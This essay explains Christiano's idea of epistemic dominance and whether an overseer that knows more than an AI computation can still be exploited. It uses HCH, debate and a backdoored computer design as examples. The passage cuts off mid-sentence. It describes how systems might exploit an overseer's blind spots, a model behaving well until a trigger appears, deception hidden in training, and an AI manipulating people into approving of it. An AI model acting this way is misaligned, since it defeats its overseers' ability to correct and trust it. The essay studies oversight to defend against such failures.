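# Whether a careful reasoner can stay better informed than a computation built to exploit it

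## The question and the ideas it rests on

A reasoner *epistemically dominates* a computation when an outside judge who hears what each of them believes would always side with the reasoner. Paul Christiano introduced the term in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) as part of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Epistemic dominance is hardest to achieve when the computation picks its outputs to exploit the reasoner's predictable mistakes.

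Suppose an engineer has to choose the design of a new computer, and her adviser submits one with a backdoor that would let an outsider take over the machine. She is the better engineer, and her answer to any question about processors, memory or encryption is more likely to be right than his. But he has read ten years of her reviews and noticed that when she estimates how long an attack would take, she works out the average and treats it as the minimum. So he puts the backdoor where an attack takes centuries on average but one attempt in a thousand succeeds in an afternoon.

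Being better informed may not protect the engineer. She knows more about computers than the adviser does, so she should be able to work out anything he can about the backdoor, but he needed only one fact about her, and she may not know it. If being better informed includes knowing that fact, she was not better informed than the adviser to begin with, and if it doesn't, being better informed is weaker protection than it sounds.

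In the discussion beneath Christiano's post, a reader asked how a computation might trick a reasoner that dominates it. The reply gave two examples, a computer design with a backdoor and a design that exploits a predictable flaw in the reasoner's thinking, such as overlooking a certain kind of consequence or equating two importantly different quantities. According to the reply, a dominating reasoner would know about either one.

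### Ascribing beliefs

The reasoner, A, answers questions and can be a person, a committee, a machine, or a large organization of people and machines. The computation, C, is any program or process to which an observer can ascribe beliefs. Here, C's outputs reach A. The adviser is one such computation.

We can find out what A believes by asking it. If A is asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes and replies "probably, though it's hard to be sure", then that is its belief about twin primes. This method would miss the beliefs of someone who speaks only Spanish, and it gives the wrong result for anyone who answers dishonestly. Christiano accepts these limits for A because the point of having A is to use its answers.

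Determining what C believes is less straightforward, because an adviser hiding a backdoor will not answer honestly and most programs don't answer questions. An observer may therefore infer C's beliefs in several ways. One is to ask C questions in whatever encoding it accepts, then either take the answers at face value or work out which underlying beliefs would explain them.

Another way to attribute beliefs to a computation is to infer them from its choices. An observer gives a chess program a position, sees which move it returns, assumes it is trying to win, and works out what it would have to believe for the move to make sense, such as that Black wins a certain line or that a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is one move's worth of time). The inferred beliefs depend heavily on the assumed goal. If the observer assumes instead that the same program is trying to play like a human, its moves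 yield beliefs about what a human would do.

One can also ignore goals and look at what the output depends on. Suppose a program returns 1 on the input 113327 and would have returned 0 if 113327 had been composite. Then in some sense the program "knows" that 113327 is prime. But 113327 is necessarily prime, so the test depends on what the program would have done in an impossible situation. Christiano is not sure that anyone can make this precise.

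The three methods give different results for the adviser. When asked, he says that the design is sound. But his choice of hiding place makes sense only if he believes that she will overlook it. The backdoor's position also depends on a fact about her mind, because he would have put it elsewhere if her habit had been different. *Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) describes Christiano's larger idea as a way to formalize honesty. Under this idea, a system counts as honest if its explicit beliefs contain as much information, from an observer's current standpoint, as any other beliefs one could ascribe to it. The adviser clearly fails this test, because he would never state his harmful belief that she will overlook the backdoor.

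A dominating reasoner must be at least as well informed as both C and its parts, under every reasonable ascription of beliefs to them. The parts matter because an otherwise harmless program can contain a component that targets the reasoner's weak points.

One commenter objected that this amounts to *prescribing* beliefs. An observer can't recover an agent's preferences from its behavior alone without assuming where the agent is irrational, and the commenter argued that beliefs should be no easier to recover. This seems right, but it does only limited harm to the definition. A has to compete with every set of beliefs that someone might attribute to C, including silly ones, so nobody needs to establish which beliefs C really has. Someone could claim that an adding program has opinions about which operations please God, but this wouldn't make A's task harder, because arbitrary opinions are easy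 to beat. C is hard to dominate only when it does real work that makes its beliefs accurate.

The answer depends heavily on what "reasonable" means. Christiano's working test is that the ascription must not do the hard work itself (a rule that credited a pocket calculator with every theorem of arithmetic would fail), and he calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition. It matters little for the adviser, since he studied the engineer and chose accordingly. It is much less clear what to say about a program that contains no description of the reasoner but still produces outputs that suit her weaknesses.

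### Informing, manipulating and exploiting

Every adviser wants to have an effect, and teachers and manipulators both choose what to say based on how the listener will respond. A good teacher picks her examples with the pupil's confusions in mind, but she is still informing the pupil because she would have taught a different conclusion if the facts had been different. A manipulator would steer the listener towards the same belief whatever the facts were.

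To exploit someone is to manipulate them at their expense. A doctor who exaggerates a risk so that a patient will take a useful pill manipulates him but does not exploit him. It is manipulation because his fear does not depend on the size of the risk. The adviser exploits the engineer through a *blind spot*, a class of cases in which her judgment errs in a way that another party can predict.

He can mislead the engineer without writing a single false sentence. His proposal may report the tests he ran, give the correct figure for the average attack, and leave her to draw the wrong conclusion. In *Epistemic Domination* (2023), the philosopher Keith Harris notes that carefully edited but genuine footage can badly mislead, especially without its context, and that a party can also shape what others believe by withholding evidence or restricting their sources.

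Harris's title is close to Christiano's term "epistemic dominance", but the two mean different things. Christiano's term concerns whose beliefs deserve trust. Harris uses "epistemic domination" to mean a one-sided ability to control the evidence available to someone else, as parents can with small children. Both relations can hold at once in opposite directions. If the engineer sees only the test results that the adviser chooses to send, the adviser dominates her in Harris's sense, but the engineer may still dominate him in Christiano's.

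Harris gives some support to the idea that knowledge protects a reasoner. A child is exposed because most of its evidence that the Earth orbits the Sun comes from what other people say. What one speaker says will not radically change the position of a reasoner with enough ability and evidence of its own. But this protects only against being kept ignorant. The engineer has the evidence she needs but misreads it, and the adviser knows how she misreads it.

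### Where the question came from

Christiano wanted to know whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is beyond human understanding. He thought the answer mattered to iterated amplification and debate, two proposals for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for one person to judge, because both seemed to depend on it.

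The idealized team is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Pace quotes Christiano's original description, in which a man called Hugh has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can in effect consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

The arrangement is useful when each copy passes on only smaller questions, because nothing would get done if every copy passed along the question he was given. Faced with a conjecture he cannot prove, Hugh might ask for three lemmas that would settle it. The copy who receives one of the lemmas proves it if he can and otherwise splits it again, and the answers travel back up. The copies form a tree, and none of them has to understand the whole argument. Nobody can build HCH itself, because it requires perfect copies of a person.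 Iterated amplification is an attempt to approximate it by training a model to take the place of the copies.

Debate uses the same tree differently. As Beth Barnes explained on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, two models that can each fill in the tree follow a single path down it until they reach a claim that a human can check. One path can be enough to test the whole tree because, if a branch contains an error, the opposing debater has good reason to lead the judge there.

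Both schemes rely on human judgment, which is what the adviser exploits. Suppose the engineer, at the top of an HCH tree, asks a copy of herself how long the fastest attack would take. The copy shares her habit of confusing averages with minima. In a debate, a rival adviser could point out the backdoor, but the engineer is the judge, and she still has to see that the average and the minimum differ. Breaking the question up may well help her see this, since the confusion is easier to spot in a question that contains little else, but it may also just repeat her mistake many times.

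This is still an open problem. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe that existing schemes for splitting up questions assume a single human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. They argue that in hard research questions, experts will still disagree about some of the pieces. Splitting a question is worthwhile as long as the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues do not claim to know how often that is true. They also point out that errors with a common source accumulate when someone combines the pieces as if they were independent, which is a particular concern for a tree made of copies of one person.

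### Methods that merely work

Many computations are beyond human understanding even though they weren't designed to exploit anyone. Christiano's example is a program that starts from a set of labeled images, searches over simple programs until it finds one that predicts the labels well, and runs that one on a new image. People may not know why the chosen program works. It might respond to a particular curve that tends to appear in pictures of dogs, and an observer could then ascribe to it the belief that the new picture contains such a curve. Its success on the labeled images is some reason to trust that belief, so a reasoner that ignored it would lose information. To dominate the program, A has to understand what its heuristics imply about the picture.

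Epistemic dominance can be very demanding. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu illustrated this with the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who compiled nearly 3,900 results, often with no explanation beyond a flash of insight or the help of a goddess. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them. To dominate every computation, HCH would have to dominate an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. Zhu granted that explicit, step-by-step reasoning can check such results but doubted that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them.

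Ramanujan's intuitions were about numbers, so when he sent his results to G. H. Hardy in Cambridge, there was no reason to expect his mistakes to cluster where Hardy checked least carefully. If a process instead tried out thousands of theorem-provers and kept the one whose proofs Hardy accepted most often, many of that prover's proofs would be accepted because they were correct. Others would be accepted because they went wrong at the kind of step Hardy tended to skim, even though nobody had set out to deceive him.

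Bowkis and colleagues similarly expect that when developers train AI research agents on human approval, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They distinguish these from what they call alien mistakes, which no human would make. Their example is an agent that writes a test for secretly disobedient behavior and gives the file a name that alerts the model being tested. A reviewer may miss that too, but only because it is unfamiliar, not because training favored mistakes that get past reviewers.

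Computations shaped by their effect on the reasoner are the reason to doubt that knowing more is enough, whether an adviser planned that effect or a selection process produced it by chance. To dominate a theorem-prover that merely resembles Ramanujan, Hardy would have to work out what its methods imply about numbers. If the prover was selected because it got past Hardy's scrutiny, he would also have to work out what its success implies about him.

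## What it means for one set of beliefs to dominate another

Whether a better-informed reasoner can still be exploited depends on what "better informed" means. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano rejects a definition on which one set of beliefs is better informed than another if it is more accurate about every quantity. No reasoner could meet this standard, because even learning a true fact will make some estimates less accurate.

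Suppose a county has 100 old bridges, 90 of which would hold a loaded truck. Someone who knows only this gives each bridge a 0.9 chance of holding. An inspector then discovers that 20 of the bridges have hidden rust. Of these, 14 would hold, as would 76 of the 80 clean bridges. So she lowers her estimate to 0.7 for the rusty bridges and raises it to 0.95 for the clean ones. But her estimates are now further from the truth for the 14 rusty bridges that would hold and the four clean bridges that would collapse.

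The inspector is now worse off on 18 bridges, though she is better informed in any ordinary sense. If we count holding as 1 and collapsing as 0, the average squared difference between her estimate and the outcome falls from 0.09 to 0.08. But better average accuracy doesn't protect her from an exploiter who can choose which bridge she has to judge, because he will choose one where she does badly.

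Accuracy is also the wrong test when someone is right by luck. Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter gives the example of two programs, one that believes P = NP (that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve) and one that believes P ≠ NP. One of them must be right about this famously hard problem, but neither has any reason for its belief. Being right through an assumption that the available evidence did not support is *epistemic luck*, and a reasoner shouldn't have to match every lucky guess.

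The inspector differs from the lucky program in that her beliefs are justified. Christiano writes that he has no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief, so he compares two sets of beliefs by asking which one an observer would trust.

### The definition

The observer is an outside judge, and 𝔼 stands for her expectations. The beliefs she compares are 𝔼¹ and 𝔼². We can think of each as an infinite table that lists a best estimate for every quantity. From her perspective, 𝔼¹ *dominates* 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

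𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

X is whatever the judge wants to know, such as the load a bridge can carry. "Bounded" means that X cannot be arbitrarily large or small. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, so an estimate of X is a probability.

Φ is a property of the two tables, and the vertical bar means "given that". Φ might be that 𝔼¹'s estimate of the load is about 40 tons, that the two tables give different estimates for the steel, or that 𝔼² gives a confident estimate of something else. A property is "nice" if it is simple to define and "open in the product topology". Open roughly means that, if the property holds, someone could confirm it by reading finitely many entries, each to finite precision. This restriction matters when X concerns the reasoner's own answers.

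The left side is the judge's best estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is her best estimate, given the same information, of 𝔼¹'s estimate of X. She usually doesn't know 𝔼¹'s estimate, so she has to guess it too. If 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼², her two estimates are equal whatever she learns about either table.

### A disagreement about a bridge

Suppose A is a panel of engineers and C is a program that forecasts bridge failures. A gives a 0.9 chance that a bridge will hold, and C gives 0.2. The judge hears both figures, and this is Φ. The right side of the equation is then about 0.9, because she knows A's estimate. If A dominates C, the left side must be the same, so she must also believe that the bridge has about a 0.9 chance of holding. She can't lower her estimate toward C's, even to 0.88.

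This could be sensible. Perhaps C noticed rust in the inspection records, while the panel knows about the rust and also that a crew has since replaced the affected beams.

If the judge moves toward 0.2, A does not dominate C. In the example of the county's 100 bridges, the panel might know nothing about the rust and give every bridge 0.9. The program can identify the 20 rusty bridges and gives each of them 0.2. Since 14 of those 20 would hold, a judge who knew these figures would settle on 0.7 for each rusty bridge rather than the panel's 0.9.

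The panel is perfectly calibrated in this example, because it gives 0.9 to 100 bridges and 90 of them would hold. The program's figure for the rusty bridges is much too low, but the judge still learns something from it that the panel's estimate leaves out, so the panel does not dominate the program. The same would be true if the bridges the program rated 0.2 held unusually often, because the judge would then raise the estimate above 0.9 on hearing that rating.

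To dominate the program, the panel would have to take the rust into account and give 0.7 to the rusty bridges and 0.95 to the clean ones. The program's opinion could then still change the judge's mind, but only before she heard the panel's. If she learned only that the program had given 0.2, she would infer that the bridge was rusty, expect the panel to say 0.7, and adopt 0.7 herself.

The judge must also defer to A over her own opinion. If she learns only that A gives 0.9, the equation requires her to believe 0.9, whatever she thought before. One commenter on the Alignment Newsletter asked why this counts as trusting A *over* C rather than just trusting A. The reply was that learning about C's beliefs never weakens the judge's trust in A, whereas she would stop trusting C's estimate if she knew A's.

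Φ can also include what C believes about A. Suppose the judge learns that C is 95% confident that the panel will miss a crack under this bridge's fresh paint. If A dominates C, she must still assign the same probability as A to the bridge holding. This makes sense only if she thinks that A has already allowed for the risk of missing such a crack, or that C is wrong about the panel. So a dominating reasoner must account for its own blind spots as well as the facts about bridges. By this standard, the engineer whose adviser hid a backdoor in her computer did not dominate him, no matter how much more she knew about processors than he did.

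Dominance also depends on how the estimates come about. Christiano points out that the judge might trust only one of two computations that produce the same beliefs. The panel might reach 0.9 after a week of load tests, while a second program prints 0.9 because its programmer typed that number in. Before she sees the results, the judge expects the load tests, but not the typed number, to track the condition of the bridge. The program doesn't become a better source if its number turns out to be right.

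### From one computation to all of them

As with the adviser, C's answers and choices may suggest different beliefs. If the forecasting program also plans delivery routes, it may answer 0.9 when we ask about the bridge but still send every truck the long way round. A program that answers differently in English and Spanish may have a separate table of beliefs for each language. To dominate C, A must satisfy the equation for every table that a reasonable ascription produces, where an ascription is reasonable if it doesn't do the difficult computation itself.

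No fixed reasoner can dominate every computation, because some computation will always have more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore considers a family of reasoners, written A[C], whose resources grow with the computation C they have to dominate. The family has *ascription universality* if A[C] dominates C for every computation C. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he compares this to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program with only a modest slowdown. He likewise wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C.

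In the *idealized* version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, so the same reasoner has to dominate every computation of that complexity without seeing the particular program. In exchange, we may assume that some parts of the reasoner work perfectly. In a debate, for example, both debaters would always find the best possible argument.

In one idealized design, HCH (the tree of humans who consult copies of themselves) scores how informative a piece of advice would be for answering a question. A perfect search finds the highest-scoring advice, and HCH uses it to answer the question. The advice can be about as long as a description of C, so it can describe something as complicated as C.

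Shah explains in the Alignment Newsletter why perfect search is useful. Suppose the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and three agents have studied it by thinking about fixed-point theorems, neural networks and democratic institutions. A has to compete with everything each of them justifiably concludes. Perfect search can pick the agent with the most important argument without using any computation, so A might need only about as much computation as that agent. But A must still state the argument in plain English, which may be difficult if the agent's beliefs are embedded in something like a physics simulation.

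Shah also worries that a perfect search for the most convincing argument will find one that is convincing for the wrong reasons. He thinks the definition allows this, since it concerns only whom we trust. That seems right if the judge is as easily convinced as A. But a judge who knows that A falls for certain bad arguments will not expect A's answer to match the truth, so from her perspective A will not meet the definition. Christiano doubts that any of his idealized designs would be universal if the humans in them could receive arbitrary inputs, because complicated inputs are likely to make people behave badly.

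In the *practical* version, A[C] also receives C as a *hint*. The hint might be a transcript of C's run or, if C is the training of a neural network, access to the training data and the network's inner workings. Suppose the forecasting program read a million inspection reports and found that bolts from one foundry tend to fail. The panel could not read them all, but it could use the transcript to find the reports about that foundry and check them.

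The hint replaces a search that the reasoner lacks the computing power to run, and Christiano does not expect a practical design to work unless its idealized counterpart does. The problem therefore splits into whether the design would dominate C if all its searches were perfect, and whether access to C is a good enough substitute for perfect search. He thinks none of the practical designs he lists is likely to be universal without some additional mechanism.

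The amount of computation matters in both versions. In the comments on his post, Christiano states some targets in terms of a budget that limits computation. For some constant k greater than 1, he wants max-HCH (HCH with perfect optimization) with a budget of *kn* to dominate max-HCH with a budget of *n*. He also hopes that HCH with advice and a budget of *kn* would dominate HCH with no advice and a budget of *n*.

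If k were 3, a reasoner would need three times the resources of the computation it was checking, and a second reasoner that checked the first would need nine times. Those requirements are large but possible to meet. If they grew exponentially with *n*, the reasoner would soon be useless against anything large. The ratio also means that A does not necessarily dominate every simpler computation, since one with half of A's resources might still have information that A lacks.

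### Whose trust counts

The equation is from one judge's perspective, and this causes trouble when she knows something that A doesn't. Suppose she thinks of a number between 1 and 100 and settles on 73. Let X be that number. Her own estimate is 73, but she expects A's to be around 50, so the two sides differ and A fails. A commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* raised this case and suggested a weaker condition:

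𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

This condition means that once the judge knows A's estimate of X, learning more about A's or C's beliefs should not change her own. She can now keep her private information. She believes the number is 73 both before and after hearing about C, so A passes.

The reply was a counterexample. Let Y be a bit that the judge knows and A doesn't. Let Z[0] and Z[1] be two quantities that A and C know and the judge doesn't. Let X be Z[Y], which is Z[0] if Y is 0 and Z[1] if Y is 1.

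For example, a convoy has to cross a river by the north bridge, which can carry 10 tons, or the south bridge, which can carry 50. X is the limit of the bridge it will cross. A and C know both limits. The judge doesn't, but she knows the convoy will go south. A thinks the two routes are equally likely, so its estimate is 30 tons. The judge hears this figure and then learns that C puts the south bridge's limit at 50 tons. Her estimate changes to 50, so A fails the weaker condition as well.

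A fails even though it knows everything C knows about the bridges. It lacks only the convoy's route, which the judge knew all along. Under the weaker condition, A doesn't need to know isolated facts like the judge's number, but it can still fail when the judge's private knowledge determines which part of A's and C's knowledge is relevant.

Christiano accepts that A must know everything the judge knows. A debate he judges may be universal from his perspective, but a debate judged by Alice can be only if he believes that Alice knows everything he does. He doesn't regard this as fatal. It means that Google's engineers could conclude that their AI serves its users reasonably well while a user with different beliefs might disagree, as is true of any product.

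It is a bigger problem if the designers deliberately restrict what A can use. One way to protect the humans inside HCH is to let each of them read only short, simple messages. But people have some knowledge and skills that they can apply only when they see a lot of material at once. If short messages keep them from using these, A will know less than an unrestricted judge and will fail from her perspective.

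One could evaluate the restricted A from a similarly restricted perspective, but would then have to show that this perspective is good enough. When a commenter asked why anyone should trust it, Christiano gave an example. Suppose you learned that you would expect good results from an AI system if you didn't know much chemistry. He said you should be fairly happy with that. The system might still cause a chemical accident that your actual knowledge of chemistry would have let you predict, but overall you shouldn't expect a safety problem.

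This reassurance is weaker when the danger is chosen to fit what the judge's perspective leaves out. If the computation has learned that the perspective omits chemistry, for example, it might arrange a chemical accident. Christiano says such restricted perspectives are needed only because the definition is deficient. He hopes a better definition would deal with justified belief directly, without depending on a judge, but he doesn't see how to find one.

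### Reading beliefs from imperfect agents

The definition also assumes that we can attribute beliefs to C, even though C may not choose rationally. Suppose C sends its trucks the long way round. Three accounts fit this behavior. If C wants the trucks to arrive and chooses well, it must think the bridge is unsafe. If it wants them to arrive but reliably makes the wrong choice, it must think the bridge is safe. It must also think the bridge is safe if it chooses well but wants the trucks at the bottom of the river.

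This problem underlies the objection that we would be *prescribing* beliefs to C. The commenter who raised the objection added that favoring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, at least for preferences.

The equation gives some support to Christiano's answer that A must compete with every reasonable ascription anyway. Suppose that under one ascription C gives the bridge 0.2, and under another, which assumes that C chooses badly, C gives it 0.8. The assumption about rationality changes the number but adds no information about the bridge, so a judge who knows how each ascription works can learn only that C avoided the bridge, whichever number she sees. If A has already accounted for whatever led C to avoid it, neither number will change her mind.

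This works only if ascribing the beliefs adds no information, so it depends on what counts as a "reasonable" ascription. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano describes a program that simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. We could ascribe many beliefs about Alice and Bob to this program, although it only tracks atoms. Someone would have to work out which arrangements of atoms amount to Alice being angry, and it isn't clear whether that counts as reading the program's beliefs or as doing the hard part of the reasoning for it.

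Christiano assumes for the sake of argument that some reasonable ascription includes these beliefs. A then has to find the translation from atoms to people, which Christiano hopes won't be much harder than finding the simulation. Too broad a definition of "reasonable" would require A to know things that C never worked out, while too narrow a definition could leave out a belief that C acts on, so that A could count as dominating C without knowing about that belief. Christiano uses examples to show which ascriptions are reasonable, so people who agree on the equation may still disagree about whether A dominates a particular program.

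### Honesty as a definition

The adviser failed a test of honesty that Hubinger calls "ascription universality." The test requires a system's stated beliefs to contain as much information as any others we could ascribe to it. It applies to a single system and involves no second reasoner.

The two definitions can give very different results. *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?*, a question posted online in 2019, gives the example of a streetlight that turns on automatically in the dark. We can say that the streetlight believes it is dark when the lamp is on and light when the lamp is off. No other ascription would tell us more, because the streetlight holds almost no information. It therefore seems to have Hubinger's property, but it would be useless for supervising anything.

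The person who posted the question later tentatively suggested that Hubinger's property might belong to the computation being supervised, which would explain how the definitions fit together. If C's stated beliefs contain everything we could learn from it, then a reasoner that understands those statements may be able to dominate C without investigating its inner workings. C's honesty would therefore make it easier for A to dominate C, while Christiano's definition is about whether A can do so when C is dishonest.

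A commenter, evidently Christiano, replied to Hubinger's post that Hubinger's version is probably the better approach in the long run, although it is a little harder to use in Christiano's earlier arguments. The commenter added that Geoffrey Irving, a colleague at OpenAI, had been calling a similar property "belief closure".

Hubinger also describes a case that either definition could miss. In it, a lookup table replaces a system that works out how to deceive its programmers. The table lists what the system would have done for every input, so it is just as dangerous. But it doesn't plan or reason, so someone who looks for beliefs only inside the table will find no deceptive ones and may conclude that it is safe. He thinks something similar could happen in practice if a training process does the harmful reasoning and leaves only the results in the finished system.

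The reply to Hubinger is that, although the table itself is easy to dominate, the reasoner should try to dominate the process that produced it, because the harmful reasoning took place there. This answers the objection but makes the reasoner's task harder. Researchers who could see everything inside a finished AI system might still need to understand the training that shaped it.

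## The argument that a dominating reasoner should not expect to be tricked

Christiano's argument that dominance protects a reasoner takes up only a few lines of *Towards formalizing universality*. If C forms a plan to trick A, and A dominates C from our perspective, then we should not expect the plan to succeed. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. A dominates C from the perspective of some judge, 𝔼.
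2. C's plan rests on beliefs that we can reasonably ascribe to C.
3. A's estimates therefore already reflect whatever those beliefs are worth.
4. A acts on its estimates.
5. So 𝔼 does not expect the plan to work.

Suppose the judge is the director of the engineer's company. The adviser's plan depends on his beliefs that one attack in a thousand succeeds within an afternoon and that the engineer will look only at the average. If the engineer dominates the adviser, her estimate of the design's security must already account for both beliefs. She will then rate the design poorly and turn it down, so the director has no reason to expect her to accept the backdoored design.

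The argument fails if nothing in C amounts to a belief about the trick. The Alignment Newsletter describes an AI system that has learned to behave well until it sees the two very large prime factors of RSA-2048, a number that is extremely hard to factor. Shah writes that we can't really say such a system "knows" it will deceive anyone. A reasoner that knew everything the system knows today could still be tricked when the factors appeared.

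### Deriving the conclusion

Shah also summarizes a semi-formal version of the argument. An overseer trains an agent by rewarding each action according to how good the overseer expects it to be, and the agent always picks the action with the higher reward. Let U(a) stand for how well things turn out for the company if it takes action a. Let a₁ be building the adviser's design and a₂ be keeping last year's. Suppose the engineer, whose expectations are 𝔼¹, rates a₁ above a₂, and let Φ be the fact that she does. If she dominates the adviser, then

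𝔼[U(a₁) | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[U(a₁)] | Φ] > 𝔼[𝔼¹[U(a₂)] | Φ] = 𝔼[U(a₂) | Φ]

The two equalities follow from the definition of dominance, applied first to U(a₁) and then to U(a₂). The inequality restates Φ. So the director must rank the two designs as the engineer does.

The result is the same if Φ also includes what the adviser believes, for example that the new design will ruin the company. The director must still side with the engineer, as with the panel and the bridge program, because an engineer who dominates the adviser has already taken into account whatever he knows.

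One commenter asked whether "expect" here meant a probability above one half. Christiano replied that the claim is much stronger than one about a fixed probability of failure. C has no expected advantage in finding an attack that A misses, so if A can't tell what C is planning, the fact that C is planning something is no evidence that harm is coming. Suppose the engineer gives a design a 2% chance of containing a working backdoor, and the director then learns that the adviser has spent months trying to hide one from her. The director's estimate stays at 2%. Some tricks may still succeed, but the adviser can't raise the director's estimate of the danger without also raising the engineer's.

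Arbital's *Informed oversight* contains an early version of the idea. It considers a strong agent that sets the rewards of a weaker one. If the reward is an "efficient" estimate of an action's true value relative to the weaker agent (roughly, one whose errors that agent can't predict), then the weaker agent expects the action that earns the most reward to also do the most good, so it has no reason to cheat. Arbital adds that an efficient estimate is hard to achieve even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. Christiano's argument is instead about what the judge expects. An adviser who wrongly thinks he has found a blind spot will still try to exploit it, but the director expects him to fail.

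### Trusting someone with every decision

The derivation resembles a result about delegation. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem that Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 about a principal deciding whether to let an agent choose for her. She *totally trusts* the agent if, whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she also expects that quantity to be at least t. By the theorem, if the two want the same things, she will be willing to hand over every decision exactly when she totally trusts the agent.

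One of their examples, applied to the engineer, shows that total trust is weaker than dominance. A design is equally likely to be sound or to contain a backdoor. If it is sound, the engineer is 80% confident that it is, and if it has a backdoor, she is 90% confident that it does. Building the design gains 1 if it is sound and loses 1 if it isn't, while scrapping it does the reverse. The director, deciding alone, expects 0 from either choice. The engineer always chooses correctly, so he gains 1 by leaving the decision to her.

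But she does not meet the definition of dominance. When she says "80% likely to be sound", the director can put the probability at 1 rather than 0.8, because she never says this about a bad design. An underconfident reasoner can therefore deserve complete trust in practice, and the equality in Christiano's definition is stricter than good decisions require.

In another respect, total trust is not enough. The engineer, like the panel that gave every bridge the same chance of holding, could deserve the director's trust on designs drawn at random. An adviser who knew which designs were insecure could still fool the engineer every time by choosing which ones she saw. Christiano's definition rules this out because it requires the judge to keep trusting A after also learning what C believes.

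The theorem's assumption of shared values also matters, because a bribed engineer could spot the backdoor and approve the design anyway. Herrmann and colleagues show that, under some technical assumptions, a principal should hand over every decision to an agent with different values only if she would agree with its preferences once she knew exactly what it believed and wanted. Dominance only ensures that A isn't fooled, so Christiano's argument also requires A to act on its estimate of what is good for the judge.

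### A hidden weakness

Christiano's first example was the computer design with a backdoor. He claims that A, the engineer, will know about any backdoor that works. This is slightly stronger than his definition supports, because the definition covers only what C, the adviser, is justified in believing. If the adviser accidentally left a second way into the machine, and neither he nor any part of him had reason to suspect it, the engineer could miss it too and still dominate him.

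Shah gives a similar example involving plagiarism. An agent that has to write a novel copies passages from a single book. Its overseer may be a much better judge of literature but still miss the copying, because it can't search every book ever written. The agent knows which book it used, so an overseer that dominated it would also know and could penalize the copying. Shah finds this the most convincing use of Christiano's idea. In his view, the whole difficulty of overseeing an agent is that the overseer doesn't know everything the agent knows.

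That seems right for the plagiarism case. Once the overseer learns a fact about a book, it needs no unusual insight to see that the novel is plagiarized. The original engineer is in a worse position, because she might see every figure in the adviser's notes, including the one attack in a thousand that succeeds in an afternoon, and still judge the design by the average and approve it.

### A predictable flaw

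Christiano's second example is a proposal that exploits a predictable flaw in A's reasoning, such as too much optimism about some kinds of activity. He adds that if A knows about the flaw and still reasons that way, A in some sense endorses doing so.

Sometimes this is a good answer. Suppose the engineer rounds all attack times to the nearest year because finer estimates take weeks and rarely change her decision. The adviser can exploit the rounding, but the engineer knows this and accepts occasional small losses to save time. The director has no reason to correct her estimates as long as they allow for those losses.

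But people can know about a flaw without correcting for it. Someone may admit that her projects usually take twice as long as she predicts, and then predict that the next one will take three weeks without adjusting for this. The engineer might likewise agree, when asked, that she mistakes averages for minima, and then make the mistake again the next time she reads a proposal.

The definition of dominance excludes this. Suppose the engineer gives a design a 0.99 chance of being secure but, asked separately, says that one in five designs she rates at 0.99 turns out to have a backdoor. A director who knows both answers will put the chance of security at about 0.8, not 0.99, so the equation fails and the engineer doesn't dominate the adviser. She can dominate him only if her estimate already takes into account what she knows about her habit.

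So Christiano's reply holds for a reasoner that dominates C, but "A will know about it" understates what such a reasoner has to do. It must use its knowledge of the flaw in every judgment that the flaw could affect. This is a demanding requirement for HCH, because one copy of a person might correctly describe the flaw while another, in a different part of the tree, rates the design without asking about it.

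The estimate must also determine the decision. Suppose the company approves designs using a score sheet that records the average attack time but not the shortest. A design may then pass even though the engineer correctly says it is unsafe. If it does, the adviser will have tricked the company, even though the engineer, whose beliefs we read off, made no mistake.

### Whether endorsement is enough

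The word "endorsed" suggests that A would approve of its own reasoning if it thought about it, but manipulation can also produce approval. The 2025 essay *Legitimate Deliberation* defines endorsement much as Christiano defines dominance. Alice endorses Bob's beliefs if she expects she would adopt them once she learned what they were. The essay then distinguishes endorsement from *legitimacy*, the ideal of good reasoning that we ought to endorse. We can be wrong about what meets this ideal, so a system that searches for whatever we would endorse most strongly is probably exploiting a mistake in how we decide.

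The essay illustrates the danger with an AI that fully endorses its own future beliefs, however it comes to hold them. Such an AI shuts down now if people will later train it to think that shutting down was right, which sounds safe. It may also manipulate those people into approving of the manipulation, if it can, because it regards their later approval as correct. The adviser might likewise start by persuading the engineer that only averages matter, and she would then defend her habit if we asked her about it.

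She would still fail the definition, because a director who knew how she had come to this view would not trust her estimates. The definition depends on the judge's endorsement. A's approval of its own reasoning adds nothing unless the judge has reason to think that A approves of good reasoning and not bad.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes how its author came to doubt a similar reply about the universal distribution, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. Christiano has argued that this method is open to attack because some simple programs describe universes whose inhabitants might simulate ours, and a predictor that took this possibility seriously would let those inhabitants influence its predictions. The author used to reply that the universal distribution reasons properly, so if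 it takes the simulators seriously, we should too, and their influence is "not really an attack at all".

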